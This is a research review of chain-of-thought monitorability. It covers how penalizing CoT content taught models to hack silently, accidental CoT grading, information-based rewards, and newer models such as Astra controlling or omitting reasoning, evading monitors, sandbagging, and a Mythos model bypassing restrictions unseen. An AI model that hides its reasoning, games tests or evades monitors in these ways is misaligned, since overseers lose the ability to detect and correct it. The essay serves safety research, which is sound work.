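Anthropic's models may be the best example of reasoning that started readable and stayed that way. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that, starting with Claude 4.5, it stopped directly rewarding CoTs but still fine-tuned its newer models on CoTs from earlier ones. The newer models' CoTs have stayed readable. However, Anthropic accidentally showed CoTs to the grader during part of the training of several recent models, so their reinforcement learning did put some pressure on the CoT.

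DeepSeek's small model is evidence for the opposite answer. Both results could hold if a readable start sets the style for a while but doesn't prevent changes that reinforcement learning favors. Readability would then depend on how long training runs and how often the developer trains on readable examples again. Roytburg and colleagues think current models' reasoning is legible largely as a by-product of how developers train them, so a training change made for another reason, such as efficiency, could also make it less legible.

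*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the cold start. It applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some previously trained on examples with written reasoning and others on examples with only final answers. Training on written reasoning made the models' CoTs more faithful, and the models needed it to learn much from scarce data or unreliable rewards. But the experiment only compared examples with reasoning to examples without it, and it didn't measure readability.

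To isolate the effect of readable examples, researchers could collect chains of thought from a model like R1-Zero and make a readable version of each with the same steps and answer. They would train one copy of a base model on the originals, another on the readable versions and a third on neither. All three would then go through the same long run of reinforcement learning, with no language reward, length penalty or further fine-tuning.

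At regular intervals, the researchers would check whether people and a weaker model could follow each copy's CoTs, and whether familiar words had changed meaning. They would need to repeat the runs because some drift is random. If the copy with the readable start remained easier to follow to the end, the readable start would have had a lasting effect. If the copies became equally hard to follow, it would only have delayed the drift.

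Researchers could also test how odd language passes from training examples to later models. They could add a harmless odd word to 5% of the readable examples and see whether reinforcement learning makes it more or less common. They could then filter the resulting chains of thought at different strengths and train new copies of the base model on them, to find out how much filtering is needed to stop the word from spreading.

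## Can readable reasoning be rewarded without teaching the model to hide things?

It can, depending on what the reward is for. Developers can reward a CoT for its form, such as staying in one language, or for how well a reader can predict the model's behavior from it. Neither reward gives the model much reason to hide anything. Developers can also penalize a CoT for its content, such as a stated plan to cheat, but models at OpenAI and Google trained this way kept cheating and mentioned it less.

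### How a penalty on content rewards silence

Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and it can either repair the program or tamper with the tests. It earns 1 if the tests pass but loses 0.5 if a monitor finds a plan to tamper in its CoT. This is what GRPO would do with one invented group of eight attempts:

| What the model does | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
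| Tampers and says so | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tampers without saying so | 1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Repairs the program | 1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Tries to repair it and fails | 2 | 0 | −1.41 |

Open tampering no longer gains anything, as the developer wanted. But silent tampering gets as much credit as a real repair and, unlike a repair, never fails. A larger penalty wouldn't solve this, because it would still apply only to attempts that mention the tampering.

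If the model never tampers silently, training can't reinforce silent tampering, and the penalty works as intended. A model with a strong prior for announcing its plans might therefore tamper less at first and only later learn to do so silently.

A reward for form, such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, doesn't create this problem, because a model can write good English whether or not it admits to tampering. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* generalizes this distinction by classifying rewards on the CoT as aligned with the reward on the output, independent of it, or in conflict with it. In the example, the output reward favors tampering and the penalty discourages the reasoning that leads to it, so they conflict.

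### OpenAI's test of the penalty

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task to earn reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for it in an advanced OpenAI model during training. When GPT-4o read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, it caught 95% of the cases of two common hacks, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

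OpenAI then used a monitor to train a less advanced model, lowering its reward whenever its CoT revealed an intent to cheat. After a modest amount of training, the model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking CoTs. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that it still cheated less often than the unpenalized model, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the CoT reads mostly like ordinary debugging, and the model then replaces a test's only check with a line that does nothing.

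That monitor had access only to the CoT. One that also had access to the model's actions could have caught such a crude hack. But reading the CoT matters most when the actions are hard to check, as with a bug hidden in 10,000 lines of new code.

OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong pressure on the CoTs of their most advanced models. If a company wants to show users tidier reasoning, it can have a separate model summarize or clean up the CoT. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the advantage of leaving the original alone is that the model learns its CoT is a private space where it can think without punishment.

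### Google's accidental penalty

Google found a similar effect in a run where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the CoT. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

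Anyone who counted hacking terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the model ended with about four times as many unmentioned hacks as at the start, and only about 10% fewer mentioned ones. It probably also wrote less about each hack it mentioned, since the count of hacking terms fell by much more than 10%.

In a comparable run after Google removed the view of the CoT, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about hacking, though the run was small and wasn't part of any released model's training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

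### Accidental grading in released models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally shown CoTs to the models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Even a grader that isn't looking for bad thoughts may give an answer a lower score if the CoT contains "I'll just guess", and the model can then learn to leave the remark out.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account of how it accidentally graded its models' chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the mistake when it built a system to detect CoT grading and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. At Anthropic, graders could see the CoT in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

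OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm, for three reasons:

- Seeing the CoT had no easily measured effect on the scores its graders gave.
- The models' monitorability, measured with the method of Guan and colleagues, stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of deliberate pressure on the CoT failed to change several of its properties. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

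Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused.

The grading could still have suppressed rare admissions. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its CoT stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. If it did, the CoT might still reveal harmful actions, but developers would have lost a sign that the model had bad goals.

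The scale of training makes even a tiny effect hard to dismiss. OpenAI's comparison of graders might have missed a change in 1% of scores. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, such a change could have affected up to 1.5 billion of them. That could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to test how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments address part of this concern, but a model's habit of rarely mentioning bad goals may respond to training pressure at a different rate from the properties OpenAI tested.

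The reviewer also had to take some claims on trust, since OpenAI didn't share all its evidence. Someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

### What Claude's readable reasoning can show

Anthropic's history of training on CoTs makes it hard to know why Claude's reasoning is readable. Starting with Claude 4.5, Anthropic stopped directly rewarding CoTs, but it still fine-tuned new models on older models' CoTs, which could have passed on a style those rewards had produced. The accidental grading then put some new pressure on the CoT.

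Claude's prior from human text might have kept its reasoning readable without any of this. But we can't tell from its tidy English whether the prior or something else is responsible, so that English is weak evidence that long training on outcome rewards leaves language intact. It is also weak evidence that Claude's CoTs reveal what the model is doing, since the models that learned to hide their cheating wrote readable prose too.

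A company's training is hard to judge from its models' CoTs. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided accidentally training against the CoT, and pointed out that OpenAI's models, including o3, seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake with later models.

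The post also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor CoTs, so protecting them wasn't one of the company's top priorities. That may help explain why the mistake recurred, but it doesn't make the resulting CoTs better evidence.

### Why leaving the CoT alone may not be enough

Models can also learn to hide things when no grader sees their CoT. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. And because a model's answer depends on the CoT before it, a safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

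Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, saw CoTs become misleading without any monitor in the training. They gave 7-billion-parameter Qwen models three kinds of task, each with a flaw to exploit:

- In basic Python problems, the model could see two of the three tests and write a program that passed only those.
- In hard math problems, any negative number counted as correct.
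- In translating theorems into the formal language Lean, any statement that compiled earned the reward, even one that said nothing.

In the math and Lean tasks, rewarding the output alone made a monitor much less accurate. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Also rewarding CoTs that the monitor judged innocent reduced its accuracy further on all three tasks.

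Another model scored the final CoTs from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether they include all the steps). The last row adds a reward for CoTs that carry information about the output.

| Training reward | Python | Math | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and looking innocent | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, looking innocent and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was at least 3.9 out of 4 in every case, so legibility scores couldn't distinguish the models that were hiding something. On math, the reward for looking innocent raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. Part of the increase in coverage may be real, because hacking also grew more slowly under this reward. Still, a CoT can look more complete and be a worse guide to what the model will do.

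### Prover-verifier games

Developers could instead reward a CoT for helping its reader reach the right conclusion. The simplest version rewards CoTs that convince the reader, but a model can earn that reward by making wrong answers persuasive.

At OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained models on school-level math, in repeated rounds:

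1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a "sneaky" one, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a new verifier on the provers' solutions, and repeat.

The sneaky prover exposed the verifier to tricks it might fall for, so the verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. The helpful prover also became more accurate. People with limited time, who had taken no part in the training, got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

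When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. Training for checkable solutions avoided this but achieved only about half the accuracy gain. The method needs problems with known answers, and they applied it to solutions written for a reader. A reasoning model's CoT contains false starts and rough work, so making it as easy to check might sacrifice more accuracy.

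Anwar and colleagues tested a related reward on reasoning models. A CoT gets +1 if it leads a fixed monitor to judge correctly whether the output is a hack, and −1 otherwise. Unlike the reward for looking innocent, this one encourages the model to reveal a hack. It worked well in their experiments, but it requires knowing which outputs are hacks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong score gives the model little information about how to change its CoT.

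### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues' main proposal rewards a CoT for making the model's own output more predictable, which requires neither a monitor nor labels. The reward is based on the mutual information between the CoT (Z) and the output (O), given the prompt (X), written I(O; Z | X). This measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output, on average, for someone who has already seen the prompt.

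To see how this relates to monitoring, let Y be the property that a monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that

(best accuracy with the CoT) − (best accuracy with the prompt alone) ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, they also show that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

So if the CoT carries no information about the output, it can't help any monitor. But information about the output isn't always useful. For example, a CoT might reveal a program's variable names but nothing about whether the program cheats, in which case all the information would be in the last term.

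In training, the reward for attempt *i* in a group of *n* is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

The model computes how likely its output was after the CoT it wrote, and compares this with the average likelihood of the same output after each CoT in the group. Suppose the group has four CoTs, and an output has a probability of 90% after its own CoT and 10% after each of the other three. The average is 30%, so the output is three times as likely after its own CoT, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, before dividing by length. If the output has a probability of 90% after all four CoTs, the reward is zero. A CoT therefore gets no reward for repeating an answer that the model would give anyway.

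When Anwar and colleagues added this reward, the model stopped hacking on the Python problems and never started on the math problems. It still hacked in the Lean task, but much less. The monitor stayed accurate on Python and math even though the model was also rewarded for looking innocent, and its final accuracy there was close to its accuracy with the reward that needs labels.

### Repairing three damaged models

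*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by several of the same researchers, uses this reward in a separate stage after other training, with no reward for solving the task. Within each group, CoTs above the 75th percentile all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

It also adds a constraint against private codes, which the reward alone would allow because the model judges its own CoTs. If the model used "salmon" to mean "cheat on the tests", the word would make a cheating program very predictable to the model but to nobody else. The constraint limits how far the model's outputs after a given CoT can move from those of a reference copy from the start of this stage. It measures this change with the χ² divergence, which increases more sharply than KL divergence when an output becomes many times more likely. Giving "salmon" a new meaning would be penalized because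 it would change the outputs that follow the word.

The researchers tested the method on three models with damaged CoTs. They had trained one, GPT-OSS-120B, with a length penalty and another, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. The third was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which they fine-tuned on invented documents, following a recipe by Haskins and colleagues. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a CoT monitor and the threat of being shut down if the monitor caught it. The model learned to disguise its reasoning even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

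| Damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length penalty | Monitorability on science questions, 0 to 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Cheating that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Documents about monitoring | Denials when a product has a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
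| | Denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitorability score, which combines coverage and legibility, was 3.79 before the length penalty, so the repair recovered a little over half of the loss on science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered only 24% of the loss on competition math. Rewarding longer chains of thought did about as well for this model, so the results for the other two models are better evidence for the method.

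For those two, the figures imply that the monitor missed much less misbehavior after the change. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% of cases with a defect to 2%. When the researchers instead rewarded the coding model for length, its CoTs grew to about the same length as the repaired model's, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

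Much of the improvement came from the model behaving better rather than describing the same behavior more honestly. The coding model mostly shifted to CoTs that already tended to produce correct programs. Its CoTs also became more accurate. Before the repair, it often described a general solution and then wrote a program that just returned the expected test results. Afterward, its programs more often matched its CoTs.

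The constraint had mixed effects. Without it, the monitor caught more of the coding model's cheating (54.5%), but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of programs that contained no cheating, compared with 3.9% with the constraint, and fewer programs passed all the tests. The customer-support model, however, did better without the constraint, disclosing every defect.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor became better at predicting from part of a CoT whether the answer would be safe. On one set, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, though the CoTs got shorter. The evidence that the CoTs had more influence on the answer is weaker. On an ethics test, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error.

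### What the information reward leaves unsolved

The reward makes CoTs informative to the model that wrote them, but not necessarily to people. The constraint discourages new private meanings, but we expect it to preserve existing ones. If a model already uses "illusions" in some private sense, the reference copy does too, so the constraint doesn't penalize that use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats legibility as a separate problem, and all three damaged models had lost information without developing a vocabulary like o3's.

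A model could also try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its CoT. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of CoTs with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of CoTs. Anwar and colleagues reported no meaningful difference in mutual information, though their estimate was 26% higher than under the ordinary prompt. Coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. In the later repair experiments, removing the copied answers hardly changed the monitorability results.

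Nobody knows yet whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. The experiments mostly tested single answers, on models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the method would take much more compute on long tasks with many actions. The method also doesn't remove a model's ability to hide its reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon generally writes its reasoning out but can suppress information when told to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has even more control over its chain of thought than current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

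### Which rewards the evidence favors

The case against penalizing content is strong, because OpenAI, Google, and Anwar and colleagues got similar results with different models and tasks. When a monitor finds a hack, a developer can fix the flaw in the task instead of punishing the model for mentioning the hack. OpenAI did this during the training run it monitored. Baker and colleagues note that even this might slightly favor hacks the monitor can't find, but they had seen no sign of it.

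Rewards for form are much safer and can keep a CoT in a language people can read, but they can't make it candid. Training that seems harmless can also have side effects. For example, safety training apparently made o3 repeat itself. Rewards for information look most promising for candor, especially where nobody can label the bad outputs in advance, but so far the evidence for them comes from two papers with overlapping authors.

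Researchers could next have a different model, which never trains with the first, calculate how predictable the output is from the CoT. Private meanings would then earn no reward, including any that the model had before this training began. This setup would resemble the frozen listeners that kept earlier agents closer to English, and it would reward CoTs for being both readable and informative. The model might learn to write for that particular reader, so researchers would need to test the CoTs on people and on other models.

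## If the text stays readable, does it still show how the model reasons?

Readable text shows only the part of the reasoning that a model writes down, and recent models can leave more of it out. KL penalties, cold starts and rewards for consistent language act on the text, so they don't ensure that a model writes out a step it can do internally, or that its clear English has much to do with its answer. By late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had both found that the newest models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and had more control over what they wrote.

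### Why capable models need to write less

Korbak and colleagues explain that a transformer has to pass a long enough series of dependent steps through its text. How long the series has to be depends on the model. Suppose one model can do 10 dependent steps before it has to write something down, and another can do 30. On a problem with 25 dependent steps, both could write in perfect English, but the first would have to write at least two intermediate results and the second wouldn't have to write any.

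A KL penalty discourages a sudden switch to empty chains of thought if the reference model hardly ever wrote them, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the model uses what it writes.

Experiments with hints also suggest that a model's CoT is more likely to show its reasoning when the model needs the CoT to do that reasoning. In these experiments, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the CoT reflects it. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes results from eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint took real computation to use, the models wrote that computation in their CoTs. The post also compares four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, from the pretrained model to the one trained on outcome rewards, and concludes that the later stages of training directly change how faithful the CoT is, sometimes making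 it less so.

### Solving problems without a CoT

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make a CoT less useful to a monitor. No-CoT capability is how well a model does tasks without writing out any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its CoT contains or looks like. Both are only proxies for monitorability, since a model could have both abilities and still write candid CoTs.

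| Part of development | What OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity in the base model improves no-CoT reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | It can increase controllability |

OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that CoTs will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

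The pretraining result gives reason to doubt that a strong prior will keep reasoning visible. A base model with lower perplexity is better at predicting text, most of it written by people, so we might expect it to have a stronger prior for human language. It also has to do more work internally to predict that text well. For example, if a textbook prints a problem and then immediately gives the answer, a model can predict the answer reliably only by solving the problem before it writes anything. As a model gets better at predicting text, it therefore needs to write out less of its reasoning.

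The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this link and calls for all the leading developers to publish their own figures. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity itself is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. That may not matter much for predicting what happens next, since all three usually change together.

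In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had warned in May that this was likely without effective intervention.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("AI Learns Mental Arithmetic and Can Dodge Monitoring?"; ifeng Tech, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. The researchers rated math problems by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models they tested was about 6 minutes.

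Both times are estimates of difficulty, and they don't mean that Astra can carry out a 40-minute plan unseen. A student's 40 minutes include false starts and slow arithmetic, and a model may recognize a shortcut from its training. A math problem needs only an answer, while a long software task requires many actions that a monitor can check. Still, a nearly sevenfold increase means there are many more tasks for which the model may not need to write down its reasoning.

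OpenAI found the same trend in its own tests of Astra. Some of these tests required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't move its working into the final response or a tool call. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer users a version of Astra with reasoning turned off, but Astra can also leave its CoT nearly empty when reasoning is on.

### Controlling what the CoT contains

In March 2026, models seemed to have reassuringly little control over their chains of thought (CoTs). OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

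Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their CoTs that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, and models did worse when they reasoned for longer. A 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability while its developers trained it on math with reinforcement learning.

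Astra, released in September, controlled its CoT much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Longer CoTs are harder to control, so OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. For one physics problem, Astra wrote its whole CoT in alternating uppercase and lowercase letters and got the right answer.

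In another test, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about "sunlight crossing a wooden desk" and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. That CoT should get full marks for legibility, but it contains nothing about the question.

A trivia question needs little reasoning, though. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in ordinary text about something else. According to ifeng Tech, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in normal use.

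### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

Controllability fell during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning but rose during Astra's. OpenAI says the rise is new among its models and that it is still looking for the cause. The two results are compatible, because the November study says only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, but the difference between them still needs an explanation.

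The training tasks could be part of the explanation. OLMo-3's reward was for solving math problems, so the reward didn't encourage the model to keep following style instructions. Developers of commercial models usually train them on a much wider range of tasks, including some that reward following detailed instructions. A model trained this way might also learn to follow such instructions in its CoT, even if no grader reads it.

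Length could also play a role. Reinforcement learning on math often makes CoTs longer, and longer ones are harder to control. Astra's tend to be short, but length can't fully explain the difference, because Astra's CoTs were much easier to control than those of the earlier OpenAI models even at the same length.

A third possibility is that a model can control its CoT more easily when it doesn't need it. A small model that has to write down every step of a calculation can't also avoid the words the calculation requires. If a model can do the calculation internally, the text can take any form. This would fit OpenAI's finding that Astra's controllability rose with its no-CoT capability. It would also explain why long reasoning, where the model probably relies more on the text, is harder to control. But a correlation during one training run is weak evidence, since many abilities improve at the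 same time.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the rise in controllability to grading pressure, and it is quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause it. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this leaves out the pretraining data, which may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring CoTs. OpenAI's later finding about model-generated data makes some kind of data a plausible cause, though text written by models is different from text about monitoring.

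Controllability depends on more than capability. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models, including weaker ones, control their chains of thought better than OpenAI's do. Training therefore seems to matter too, and a developer may be able to reduce controllability again. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can do this in future runs.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's lower monitorability among the most important facts about the model's launch. For the detailed tests in the system card, OpenAI used the evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* and varied how much information the monitor received.

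| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- |
| CoT only | Worse at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer CoTs |
| Actions and final answers only | Better |
| Everything | Worse at most lengths |

The CoT-only results declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter CoTs, or almost none, which left the monitor without the evidence it needed. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long CoTs.

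It remained in two others. One consists of health questions in which OpenAI changes something in the prompt and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. The change did shift Astra's answers, but its CoTs gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Such influence is hard to detect one case at a time. Suppose a hint makes a model recommend a certain drug to 60% of patients instead of 40%. A third of those recommendations are due to the hint, yet the CoT behind each could be a sensible argument for the drug.

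Wording caused some of the difference on programming tasks that couldn't be completed honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code organization. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's descriptions, like o3's use of "scoreboard" for a grader, show how familiar words can mislead a monitor, although Astra's words keep their usual meanings.

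Astra's better results with the monitor that saw only actions and answers are partly a real improvement, since its final answers to some questions disclosed more about what had influenced them. But on a test that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the leak less skillfully than Sol.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitors, which it did better than Sol. It could deliberately do badly on a test without a specialized monitor detecting this, and it sometimes got past parts of OpenAI's internal monitoring. But in one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that read both the CoT and the actions missed almost nothing. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol overall.

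AISI's results suggest that developers can't simply replace the CoT with a record of the model's actions. ifeng Tech reports that in the institute's most weakly protected simulated environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got past the restrictions without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of test runs, so these successes amount to about 16% of all runs. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

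Astra's decline drew attention partly because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned about it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki coauthored the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

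### When training makes CoTs more informative

Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had reported more encouraging results. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer CoTs were usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't materially reduce monitorability. They also found that a developer could sometimes get similar performance and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this used more computing power.

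Astra's CoTs also become easier to monitor as they get longer, but at the same medium setting for reasoning effort, they are much shorter than Sol's. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by having Astra reason for longer, though this would cost more. Padding the CoT with extra words wouldn't have the same effect. Models often write more because a problem takes more steps, and the monitor may benefit from those steps rather than from the added length.

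Reinforcement learning can make a CoT more monitorable even without a reward for monitorability. Other researchers had reported such improvements early in training on problems with checkable answers and called them a "free gift". Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this with several model families and kinds of training data. They found that the improvement isn't universal and depends heavily on the data, particularly on whether it is diverse and includes practice in following instructions.

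Given this result, training probably doesn't just make the CoT less informative, since the same kind of reward can also make it more informative. Likewise, in experiments by Yu and colleagues, outcome rewards made the CoT matter more to the answer on some puzzles and less on others. But we can't infer from gains early in a run what will happen later. A model may at first learn to write down more of the reasoning it needs, then leave out some steps once it can do them internally.

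Xiong and colleagues found that instruction-following data helps make CoTs more informative, but it could also make them more controllable if it teaches a model to follow instructions about its CoT. A developer would need to measure both effects over the same run to see whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

### Latent reasoning

So far, models have moved reasoning out of the text while still writing one token at a time. Developers can also design a model to do more of its reasoning internally, in two main ways.

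In a looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, information passes through the same layers several times before the model chooses its next token. A model with 60 layers that goes through them four times does 240 layers of processing per token. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more processing between one word and the next.

In the more radical design, the model reasons without words. An ordinary model turns its final activations, a long list of numbers called a vector, into probabilities for the next token, picks one token and feeds it back in. A model that reasons in vectors feeds the vector itself back in, repeats this many times, and produces words only when it answers.

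Reasoning in vectors may be more efficient than reasoning in tokens, because a token holds very little information. A token chosen from 100,000 options can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as much. A model can't use all that room, because many of the possible vectors would be too similar to tell apart. But with a vector, the model could keep several possible next steps open instead of committing to one, as it does when it writes a word. It also wouldn't need tokens for words such as "the", which are there mostly for grammar.

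Training a model to reason in a chain of vectors is slower than training an ordinary model on existing text. The tokens in existing text are all known in advance, so the computer can process them all at once, but each vector depends on the one before it, so the computer has to work them out in order.

Reasoning in vectors also removes the human-text prior from the reasoning, because that prior comes from text people wrote, which contains no activation vectors. A developer could still penalize a model for moving away from a reference model's vectors, but those would be unreadable too. Readable examples, filters for mixed languages and rewards for consistent English could apply only to the model's answer, which could be in flawless English however the model had reasoned.

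Some human influence would remain because the model formed its internal concepts by learning to predict human text. In a looped model, the anchors would still apply to the words in the CoT, but those words might express a smaller part of the reasoning.

Astra may already be a looped model. draganover cites a news report that it is, and *Astra is hard to monitor* refers to OpenAI's use of recurrent depth. OpenAI said that architecture didn't cause the increase in controllability, but architecture could still contribute to Astra's ability to solve problems without a CoT. The November study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability.

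### Could latent reasoning be good for alignment?

Reasoning in vectors instead of words might leave less accidental residue, because training can assign credit more precisely. When a model reasons in words, choosing each word interrupts the chain of calculation, so a developer can't trace the answer's success directly back through it. With vectors, a developer can calculate how a small change in each one would affect the probability of the right answer, and a vector that makes no difference would get almost no credit. But that precision would also make any private code that helps the model develop faster, and nobody could read it.

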